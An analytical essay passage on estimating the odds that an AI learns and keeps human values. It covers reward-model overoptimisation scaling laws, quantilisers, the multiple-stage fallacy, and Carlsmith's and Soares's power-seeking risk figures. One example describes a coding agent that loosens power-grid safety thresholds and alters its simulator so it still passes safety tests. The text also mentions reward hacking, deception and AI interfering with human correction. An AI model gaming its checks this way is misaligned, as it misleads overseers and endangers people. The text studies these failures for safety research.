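Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and checked how the gold model scored the results.

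They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed

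R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the errors eventually reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls to 1.16 with 60,000 answers and to zero with about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

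Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

These experiments probably understate the problem. Gao and colleagues measured only the difference between the small reward models and the gold one, so their results leave out anything that raters get wrong about human values. They also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves might not apply to models that are.

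Developers can also train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, in experiments that used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

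√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. The test of the dependence on M used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gold scores with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well.

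If the formula is right, the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Developers who allow a KL divergence much larger than log M gain nothing and risk over-optimising. But the theory behind the formula treats the value of each response as independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about any other response. If Kosoy is right about pretraining, a model that already has good concepts should learn more from each comparison.

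### Why low average error isn't enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on examples like those in its training data. For an optimiser, the important measure is regret, the gap between the best true value it could have achieved and the value it did achieve. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. For any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic sets of training data for which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead an optimiser to high regret.

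Suppose a score is exactly right except for one outcome in a million, which it rates 100 points too high. Its average error is only 0.0001. A system that chooses among 100 outcomes will almost never encounter an overrated one, but a system that chooses among ten million almost certainly will. If true values vary by only a few points, it will then choose an overrated outcome.

There is a guarantee for limited searches. No outcome is more than n times as likely under best-of-n sampling as it was originally, so

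average error after selection ≤ n × average error before selection.

The average error is at most 0.01 for 100 outcomes, which is excellent, but the limit rises to 1,000 for ten million outcomes, which is too high to be useful. A forecaster who hears that a representation of values is "99.9% accurate" therefore also needs to know how many options the system will consider.

### How much information a safe goal needs

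In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make its goal safe. They consider goals that depend only on outcomes, such as curing a disease, and call a result catastrophic if it is much worse than leaving things alone. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs a power grid and tries to minimise the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests, and a disastrous blackout becomes much more likely.

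Any one failure of this kind is easy to rule out in advance, but there are too many to list. Their theorem says that the goal must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable system could achieve any particular outcome it aimed for (using the most achievable outcome, and averaging over possible worlds). D is a KL divergence that grows as outcomes chosen for an arbitrary goal get worse compared with the required level of safety. If the required level is 0.5, an arbitrary goal gives about 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the goal needs at least 4 million. At one bit per yes-or-no comparison, learning such a goal from comparisons alone would take at least 4 million of them.

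The division by p comes from the need for backup plans. A designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the goal has to rank many of them correctly. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a real coding agent, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes but still treats the groups as independent. The learned-model approach depends on this independence assumption being false. A model with a good concept of suffering can recognise it in situations that nobody has labelled, and its training text contains a lot of information about what people want. The theorem is therefore a better argument against goals learned only from labels than against goals that use a model's existing concepts,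 though it would still apply to whatever those concepts fail to cover.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want can make a system better than doing nothing, as long as the system doesn't optimise too hard.

### Searching less

The most obvious remedy is to stop optimising early. It's hard to know when to stop, because developers can see the score rise but usually can't see the true value start to fall. They can pay people to rate outputs carefully at several levels of optimisation and stop when the ratings no longer improve, but this fails if the ratings have the same errors as the score. A fixed limit on KL divergence isn't a reliable stopping rule either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so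 a limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

Developers can also use a stricter limit than KL divergence to keep a system close to familiar behaviour. One design, which Jessica Taylor called a quantiliser, chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of ordinary actions. No action then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so if ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the new chance is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even with heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, the model exploited such errors by making some outputs a thousand or even a million times more likely, which barely increased the KL divergence.

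The guarantee weakens quickly when a system acts many times. If each of three successive actions can become 100 times as likely, the whole sequence can become a million times as likely, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The guarantee also requires ordinary behaviour to be safe. People want advanced AI partly because it might do things nobody has done before, but a system that stays near familiar behaviour will rarely do them.

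Another option is to cap the score so that no single error can be enormous. This prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but sometimes the true values have heavy tails too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both were beyond the cap.

### Uncertainty and asking people

A system could keep several hypotheses about what people want instead of relying on one. In the simplest version, developers train several reward models and either average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest. Aouad and colleagues note that both methods can reduce over-optimisation.

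Averaging reward models removes only the errors they don't share. Suppose that, in the earlier example with equal variances, half of the error's variance is common to every model. Averaging a large number of models would then raise the expected value of the option chosen from 10,000 from 2.7 to about 3.1, compared with 3.9 for a perfect measure. Adding more models would not close the remaining gap, and errors that come from the raters will mostly be shared.

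Uncertainty also gives a system a reason to consult people. In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then can't eat. Van Roy suggests the story would have ended well if whoever granted the wish had first asked, "are you really sure? even food?" *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a system uncertain about what a person wants has an incentive to seek that person's supervision.

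Under Kosoy's rule, a system asks whenever its leading hypotheses strongly conflict. This handles the Midas case, because "he wants gold" and "he wants to be rich and alive" disagree about whether his food should turn to gold. The rule doesn't help when every hypothesis makes the same mistake. If none of them accounted for Midas's need to eat, for example, the system wouldn't ask about food. Hadfield-Menell found that a system whose model of someone's preferences leaves out features she cares about can go on making bad choices indefinitely.

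People can also keep correcting the goal as the world changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people replace the score at regular intervals with one that covers whatever currently matters most to them at the margin. Each step makes them better off if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If the system also leaves everything outside the current score unchanged, and people choose carefully what to include each time, the process eventually reaches the best possible outcome.

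These conditions are hard to meet. Someone who can't list everything she values will have trouble telling a system not to change the things she left out. If the system might waste resources, the only policy in the model that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. People also have to notice when things get worse, and the system must not interfere with their corrections.

Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback k times as optimisation proceeds would raise the final true reward by βd log k, if α and β stay the same. Each additional round adds less than the last. Retraining corrects errors that appear when the model produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not the steady loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α.

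### A probability for a stated amount of optimisation

Whether the representation holds up depends on how much optimisation is applied and what "holding up" means, so a forecast should specify both. The amount of optimisation could be choosing the best of 100 plans. One definition of holding up is that people would, on reflection, judge the chosen outcome to be at least as good as what the system would have done without searching.

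An estimate of optimisation pressure should include every kind of selection. If developers train 50 versions of a system and keep the one with the best scores, and that version then picks the best of 100 plans, the process has selected from up to 5,000 options. The trial and error in Wentworth's default scenario involves a lot of selection. If a system uses its representation only to reject bad actions, the pressure depends on how hard the rest of the system searches for actions that get past this check.

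A forecaster can then divide the possibilities by type of error. The probabilities below assume that the representation, identification and adoption conditions hold. The first row follows from the normal model with equal variances, and the other figures are invented.

| Type of error | Probability of this type | Holds up: best of 100 | Holds up: best of 10,000 | Holds up: unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
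| Light-tailed and unrelated to value | 20% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Much larger in unfamiliar cases | 50% | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Something important missing | 30% | 90% | 50% | 5% |

For the best of 100, the estimate is

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.92.

The same calculation gives about 65% for the best of 10,000 and 24% for an unlimited search. A forecaster with one set of beliefs about the representation could therefore quote any of these three numbers.

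The type of error hardly matters for a light search, since every row gives at least 90%. For an unlimited search, the case the fragility of value argument concerns, 20 of the 24 percentage points come from the chance that the errors are harmless, so anyone estimating the strict statement of success should concentrate on that chance. Gao and colleagues' results are a reason to estimate it as low, because the true reward fell in their experiments, and harmless errors would not have caused that.

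Someone estimating the probability of the weak statement for a research assistant should look for tests that involve as much searching as the assistant does. If careful judges find that true value is still rising at 1,000 options, it's reasonable to expect decent results at 2,000. The successful prediction from 1,000 to 60,000 answers gives some support for extrapolating further, but only for the same kind of model and the same method of optimisation. It provides very little evidence about a system that can invent plans unlike any the judges have seen.

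## Combining the numbers and checking for errors

By the chain rule, multiplying the estimates for the four conditions gives the correct probability that all four hold, if the estimates are correct. But people make predictable mistakes in such estimates, and the product covers only one way to succeed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6% (0.5⁶). By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

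The 2% wasn't necessarily a bad estimate, since the nomination surprised a lot of people. But if Trump had survived four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should have been well above 50%.

Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation that people estimate later stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Even people who know to make this assumption don't adjust their estimates enough, he says, because imagining an early success affects them less than seeing one. He adds that people overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can get a low total for almost anything by adding stages.

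Suppose something has a 90% chance of happening, and a sceptic describes it as 24 steps that must all go right. Giving each step 95% sounds generous, but it makes the overall probability only about 29% (0.95²⁴). To reach 90%, each step needs about 99.6%, which most people would call overconfident.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate things this way, and called it "a doomed methodology". He used Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, he had given a low probability to simulated brains being too expensive to run, because a civilisation that had reached that stage would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems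 alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman also gave the example of businesses, which successfully estimate how many people will complete a process by estimating each step and multiplying. He says this does much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has a count of AI systems that represented human values and then acted on them. Kaufman is right that the arithmetic is sound, but a forecaster has to make sure each estimate assumes the earlier steps happened.

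### Easy worlds and hard worlds

A commenter in a later discussion of the fallacy gave an extreme example. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The probability of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is 1/3, not (1/3)¹⁰⁰, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be blue too.

The four conditions could have a weaker connection of the same kind. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose each condition has a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

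0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

Now suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In an easy world, values are simple for networks to learn and training generalises well, so each condition has a 90% chance. In a hard world, each has a 30% chance. Any one condition still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.33.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster reconsiders which world she is in after each success.

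| Condition | Chance of the easy world, if the earlier conditions hold | Chance that this condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 50% | 60% |
| Identification | 75% | 75% |
| Adoption | 90% | 84% |
| Robustness | 96% | 88% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 33%. Someone who gave robustness 60% after assuming the other three conditions held would be making Silver's mistake.

Nearly 99% of the total probability of success comes from the easy world, so asking which world we're in is more useful than refining the four estimates. Evidence that raised the probability of the easy world to 80% would raise the total to about 53%.

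Dependence can also lower the total, because a model that predicts people better may make representation more likely but identification harder. Suppose a strong predictor has a 90% chance of meeting the representation condition and then a 30% chance of meeting the identification condition, while a weak predictor has a 30% chance and then a 90% chance. If the model is equally likely to be a strong or weak predictor, the chance of meeting both conditions is 27%, but multiplying the average chances of 60% for each condition gives 36%.

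How an earlier step succeeded also matters. Another commenter pointed out that a team that keeps discovering problems and then fixing them is less likely to prevent the next one. A team that foresaw every earlier problem deserves more confidence.

### How 5% became 77%

The best-documented dispute over this method is about the probability of catastrophe rather than success. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued from six premises that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares replied with his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, later reviewed the same premises.

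| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI that plans and understands power is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Misaligned systems do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
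| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the number of premises. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their combined estimate will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith also had a three-premise version, and his 5% falls between those figures. Soares himself got 77% from the three-premise version and 69% from the six-premise one, though he hadn't changed his mind about anything.

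But the number of premises can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 69%, since both totals come from the same six premises. Soares's figures for the three middle premises (alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment) multiply to nearly eight times Carlsmith's. Carlsmith attributed the gap to the combined effect of being more optimistic than Soares about many separate things, such as how easy alignment is and how well societies respond to accidents.

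Carlsmith did accept one correction for dependence. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a higher figure for disempowerment to reflect this correlation. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%. According to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, he raised his estimate to over 10% a year later, though not necessarily for this reason.

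The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their figures for the premises. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap, but so could multiplying the group's typical answers. Suppose half of a panel gives 90% to each of two premises and the other half gives 10% to each. The average for each premise is 50%, which gives a product of 25%. But the members' individual products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Having each person multiply their own estimates before combining them across the group avoids this problem.

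### Which side has to get everything right

Carlsmith had also rephrased his argument in terms of survival. Soares didn't think this helped, because survival requires only one of the premises to fail. Even odds on each of six premises would then give humanity a 63 in 64 chance of surviving. He suggested also listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as having 20 years to prepare, alignment being fairly easy and researchers taking the problem seriously. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

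Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that humanity might not need all three to survive. In his view, each argument has a true amount of "conjunctiveness", meaning how many separate things must be true for it to hold, and a good breakdown shows exactly that amount. His example of a highly conjunctive claim is that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery, then be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks a hidden factor that links several premises should become a premise itself, as the easy world did above.

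The learned-model approach succeeds only if everything goes right, so the fallacy would make it look less promising than it is. Soares's test is to describe failure as a series of requirements too. Suppose that for a system to fail, training must pick out the wrong concept, tests must miss the problem, and developers must not fix it in time. At 60% each, the chance of failure would be 22%, leaving a 78% chance of success. Treating success as four independent conditions at 60% each gave a 13% chance of success.

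The two estimates can't both be right. The list of failures is worse because it leaves out some ways a system can fail. For example, the model might contain no usable representation of values, the right representation might break down under optimisation, or developers might find a problem in time but be unable to fix it. The exercise is still useful because it draws attention to testing and repair, which are easy to forget when estimating the four conditions.

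### Stories that hide their steps

Refusing to split a claim is also risky because, as Carlsmith pointed out in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, it can obscure how many things the claim depends on.

An overall estimate can be checked by working out the probability it implies for each condition. Someone might estimate a 60% chance that the learned-model approach succeeds, reasoning that a system that predicts people has to understand what they care about. Since training takes the easiest path, and the easiest way to satisfy people is to use that understanding, they conclude that the system will end up pursuing what people care about. If the four conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 88%, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.6. This reasoning omits robustness, so the person has probably not asked whether 88% is reasonable for that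 condition when a system searches hard for high-scoring outcomes.

A forecaster can catch both errors by writing down a direct estimate before multiplying. If the product is much lower than the direct estimate, she should check whether she assumed the earlier steps had held when she estimated the later ones. If the direct estimate is much higher than any plausible set of factors allows, she probably found the story too convincing. Averaging the two without finding the reason for the gap would keep part of whichever mistake she made.

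### What lists do to judgement

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why the way somebody describes an event changes how likely it seems. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events by how much support comes to mind for each. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis and s(A) is the support for the alternative,

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Listing the ways something could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, brings more support for it to mind. People assign a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two descriptions mean the same thing.

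One possible explanation is that people take a detailed description as a hint. To test this, the researchers asked people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. The digit obviously wasn't a hint, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100. Physicians at Stanford made similar errors about a hypothetical patient. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), staff from large international accounting firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely after researchers split it into four equivalent ones.

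These experiments involve different ways for something to happen, whereas Silver's stages all had to happen. But a list of necessary steps is also a list of ways to fail. Suppose a forecaster begins with 2 units of support for success and 8 for failure, so she estimates a 20% chance of success. Reading about missing representations, biased raters, jailbreaks and Goodhart's law then raises her support for failure to 18. Her estimate falls to 10%, even if she had already allowed for these problems in a general way. If she then thinks of specific ways to succeed, and her support for success rises to 4.5, her estimate returns to 20%.

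The experiments don't show which description produces the more accurate judgement. People may exaggerate the risks on a list or neglect those left off it. The effect can also reverse. In one experiment, some people judged how likely alcohol was to freeze at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged how likely petrol was to freeze at a lower temperature than alcohol. The two groups' average answers added up to less than 100%. The safest policy is to list routes to success and causes of failure in about equal detail, and to distrust an estimate that changed a lot without new evidence.

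### Other routes

So far, the product covers one route. If another route could bring about the same event, the forecaster should add its chance without counting the overlap twice. Suppose ordinary training has a 13% chance of producing the intended system, and researchers who retarget a search by hand have a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.87 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22.

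The two routes probably aren't independent, since both need a usable representation of human values. If the second could work only where the first did, the total would still be 13%. If the two could never both work, it would be 23%. A forecaster who can't estimate the dependence can still say that the total is between 13% and 23%.

Both routes also have to lead to the event being forecast. Adding safeguards to a partly aligned system could make the weak statement of success more likely to be true, but it wouldn't make the system act on an accurate representation of human values.

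### When the whole framework is wrong

A calculation can be correct and still be about the wrong thing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of an event *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

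Their main example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues say that this correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But they had arguments with small chances of error in mind. The four conditions are much less secure. Human values might not be the kind of thing a model can represent, or advanced AI might not have separate parts that match "representation" and "adoption". If there is a 30% chance that the framework is wrong, and the approach would then have a 10% chance of working for reasons nobody has described, the 22% becomes

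0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.18.

The correction is proportionally much larger for an extreme estimate. Suppose multiplying many probabilities gives the strict statement a 0.1% chance. If there is a 10% chance that the framework is wrong, and the statement has a 5% chance of being true in that case, the estimate rises to about 0.6%. The chance of a wrong framework would also lower a forecast of 99.9%.

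Wentworth's 70% already allows for the chance that the theory of natural abstraction is wrong, so anyone who starts from it should correct only for other errors. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model built from it and the calculation separately. The theory could be right about how networks learn concepts, but the four-step model could still leave out something essential, such as developers testing and repairing the system. Simple mistakes are also common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* cited by Ord and colleagues, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

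A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. But two estimates by the same person, or by two people who learned the subject from the same essays, are unlikely to have independent errors.

### Looking for a track record

The 10% for the case where the framework is wrong needs a basis. Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often similar past cases (the reference class) succeeded. There are no past attempts to give a very capable system human values, so any reference class has to consist of less similar cases.

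Networks learn some concepts without instruction, such as the sentiment of a review. This is fairly encouraging, but it is evidence only about whether a model represents human values. The auditors found planted behaviours roughly 20–60% of the time, which is evidence about whether we can identify those values in the model, but human values are probably harder to recognise. Today's AI assistants mostly behave well, but they don't search for outcomes nearly as hard as the systems that worry people most.

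Soares and Carlsmith also chose different comparisons. Soares likens the hope that alignment won't be very hard to thinking "maybe my code won't have bugs", and programs rarely work the first time. Carlsmith expects developers to release AI gradually, learn from what goes wrong and restrict systems that cause trouble. Software is much more likely to work after years of testing and correction than on its first run. Which rate applies to AI depends on whether developers will notice mistakes while they can still fix them, so choosing between the comparisons requires settling much of the original dispute.

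Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes being required to set a probability equal to a base rate from being permitted to. He also allows that a judgement may be indeterminate, with no single correct number, which seems right here. A forecaster could use 2–20% instead of exactly 10% for the case where the framework is wrong. The estimate in the last example would then be 16–21%, so her uncertainty about the reference class wouldn't change it much.

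### Comparing published estimates

Published figures range from a few per cent to well over half, but they often describe different events. Carlsmith's third premise, that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive, is useful for comparison. If the premise is false, ordinary development has a reasonable chance of producing aligned AI. The three middle rows therefore show 100% minus each forecaster's figure for the premise.

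| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Ordinary training leads to an AI that pursues a basically correct model of human values | About 10% |
| Soares | Aligned AI isn't much harder to build, assuming the earlier premises | 10% |
| Superforecasters | The same | 42% |
| Carlsmith | The same | 60% |
| A commenter on alignment by default | Alignment is "solved by default" | 50–70% |

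Wentworth and Soares both estimate 10%, but they probably disagree. Soares is using Carlsmith's standard, which counts an AI as aligned if it doesn't seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, and this is much less demanding than having correct human values. If Soares thinks the easier standard has only a 10% chance of being achievable, he presumably gives Wentworth's a lower chance. Carlsmith gives the easier standard 60%, but he and Wentworth could still agree completely about how likely an AI is to have correct human values.

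The commenter's 50–70% is the hardest to interpret, because "solved by default" doesn't specify how the problem would be solved or what would count as solving it. The commenter had come to think that deceptive behaviour was unlikely to develop in training, whereas deception is the failure Wentworth most expects. This disagreement accounts for some of the gap between their estimates, but some must also come from the commenter's wider definition.

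To separate differences in definition from real disagreement, each forecaster can also estimate the other's event. Suppose one person gives 10% for the middling statement of success and another gives 60% for the weak one. The first then gives 50% for the weak statement, and the second gives 20% for the middling one. They differ by only ten points on either event, so definitions account for 40 of the 50 points between their original estimates. The exercise takes a few minutes and could prevent a long argument.

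### Comparison with IRL and HCH

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth says alignment by default is arguably more likely to work than many elaborate proposals, including IRL and HCH, which is a bolder claim than his 10% estimate. In HCH schemes, an AI imitates a person who can pass questions to many assistants, who can do the same in turn.

Wentworth compares the best case for each approach. IRL would learn a utility function that approximates human values, which probably aren't a utility function. HCH would be as aligned as a person in charge of an enormous bureaucracy. Alignment by default would produce an AI with a basically correct model of human values, so errors shouldn't grow from one generation to the next. In his closing summary, Wentworth limits the claim to the case where such errors turn out to be a major long-term obstacle.

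Kosoy suspected that he had looked harder for flaws in the other approaches than in his own. She thought an HCH bureaucracy could be aligned or not, depending on how it was organised. If groups of people can pursue things that none of their members want, a predictive model might learn those group values as a natural concept too, and then his approach could fail in the same way. She also pointed out that IRL can use a pretrained model's concepts, so IRL and his approach aren't really rivals.

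Wentworth replied that he had only been comparing best cases, and that by IRL he meant methods that learn a utility function. He agreed that a version of IRL looking for the right kind of object could, in the best case, find people's true values.

Kosoy's criticism seems right, because the approach with the best possible result may not be the one most likely to succeed. Wentworth gives alignment by default about a 5% chance in the long term. A rival with a 30% chance of working initially would match this if its success had only a one in six chance of lasting. Wentworth explains why a rival's success might not last, but he doesn't estimate how likely IRL or HCH is to work initially, and his claim depends on that likelihood.

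Soares has a separate reason for pessimism about HCH. His review of Carlsmith discusses related proposals by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to combine many weak, deferential systems into a powerful one. Soares expects that the combination mostly wouldn't be very capable, and that if it were, it wouldn't stay deferential. That would lower HCH's short-term chance, but comparing it with the learned-model approach requires looking for equally specific objections to that approach first. It would be fairest for the same person to write the case against each.

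If IRL can be built on a pretrained model, a forecaster shouldn't add IRL's chance of success to that of the learned-model approach as though the two were independent, because that would count much of the probability twice.

### Using the estimate to choose research

People who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do. The commenter who gave 50–70% concluded that faster AI progress was good on balance, and compared it to a bet with a 70% chance of gaining 1,000 units of wellbeing and a 30% chance of losing 1,000, which gains 400 units on average. Another commenter replied that someone with a disease that would kill him unless it cleared up wouldn't stop looking for a cure because the chance of it clearing up was 50–70%. This second commenter also thought the stakes were far from equal, since aligned AI arriving a year sooner adds only one good year, while misaligned AI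 could ruin the whole future. If the possible loss in the bet were 10,000 units, the bet would lose 2,300 units on average.

For someone deciding what research to fund, the separate factors are more useful than the total. Let P be the product of the four conditional probabilities. If research raises one of them from p to p + d and leaves the others alone, the total rises by

P × d / p.

Adding a fixed number of percentage points to one estimate raises the total most when that estimate is the smallest. Suppose the estimates are 80% for representation, 30% for identification, 60% for adoption and 70% for robustness, which multiply to about 10%. Adding ten percentage points to identification raises the total by 3.4 points, compared with 1.3 for representation. Wentworth's focus on identification fits this rule, though he adds that researchers who found the embedding would still need a way to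 transfer it to new systems.

The rule compares equal improvements, which may not cost the same. If ten points on identification cost five times as much as ten points on representation, the money is better spent on representation. If research tends to improve factors by a fixed percentage, working on the smallest one has no advantage, because doubling any factor doubles the total.

Dependence between the conditions can reverse the advice. In the earlier example, identification has a 90% chance of success in the easy world and 30% in the hard world. Research that added ten points only in the easy world would raise the overall chance of success by about 3.6 points. The same improvement in the hard world would add less than 0.14 points, because the other three conditions would probably fail. Better identification tools are most useful if they work in worlds where the other conditions are likely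 to hold. In the hard world, a funder would have to improve several conditions together. Raising all four from 30% to 60% would increase the chance of success there from under 1% to 13%.
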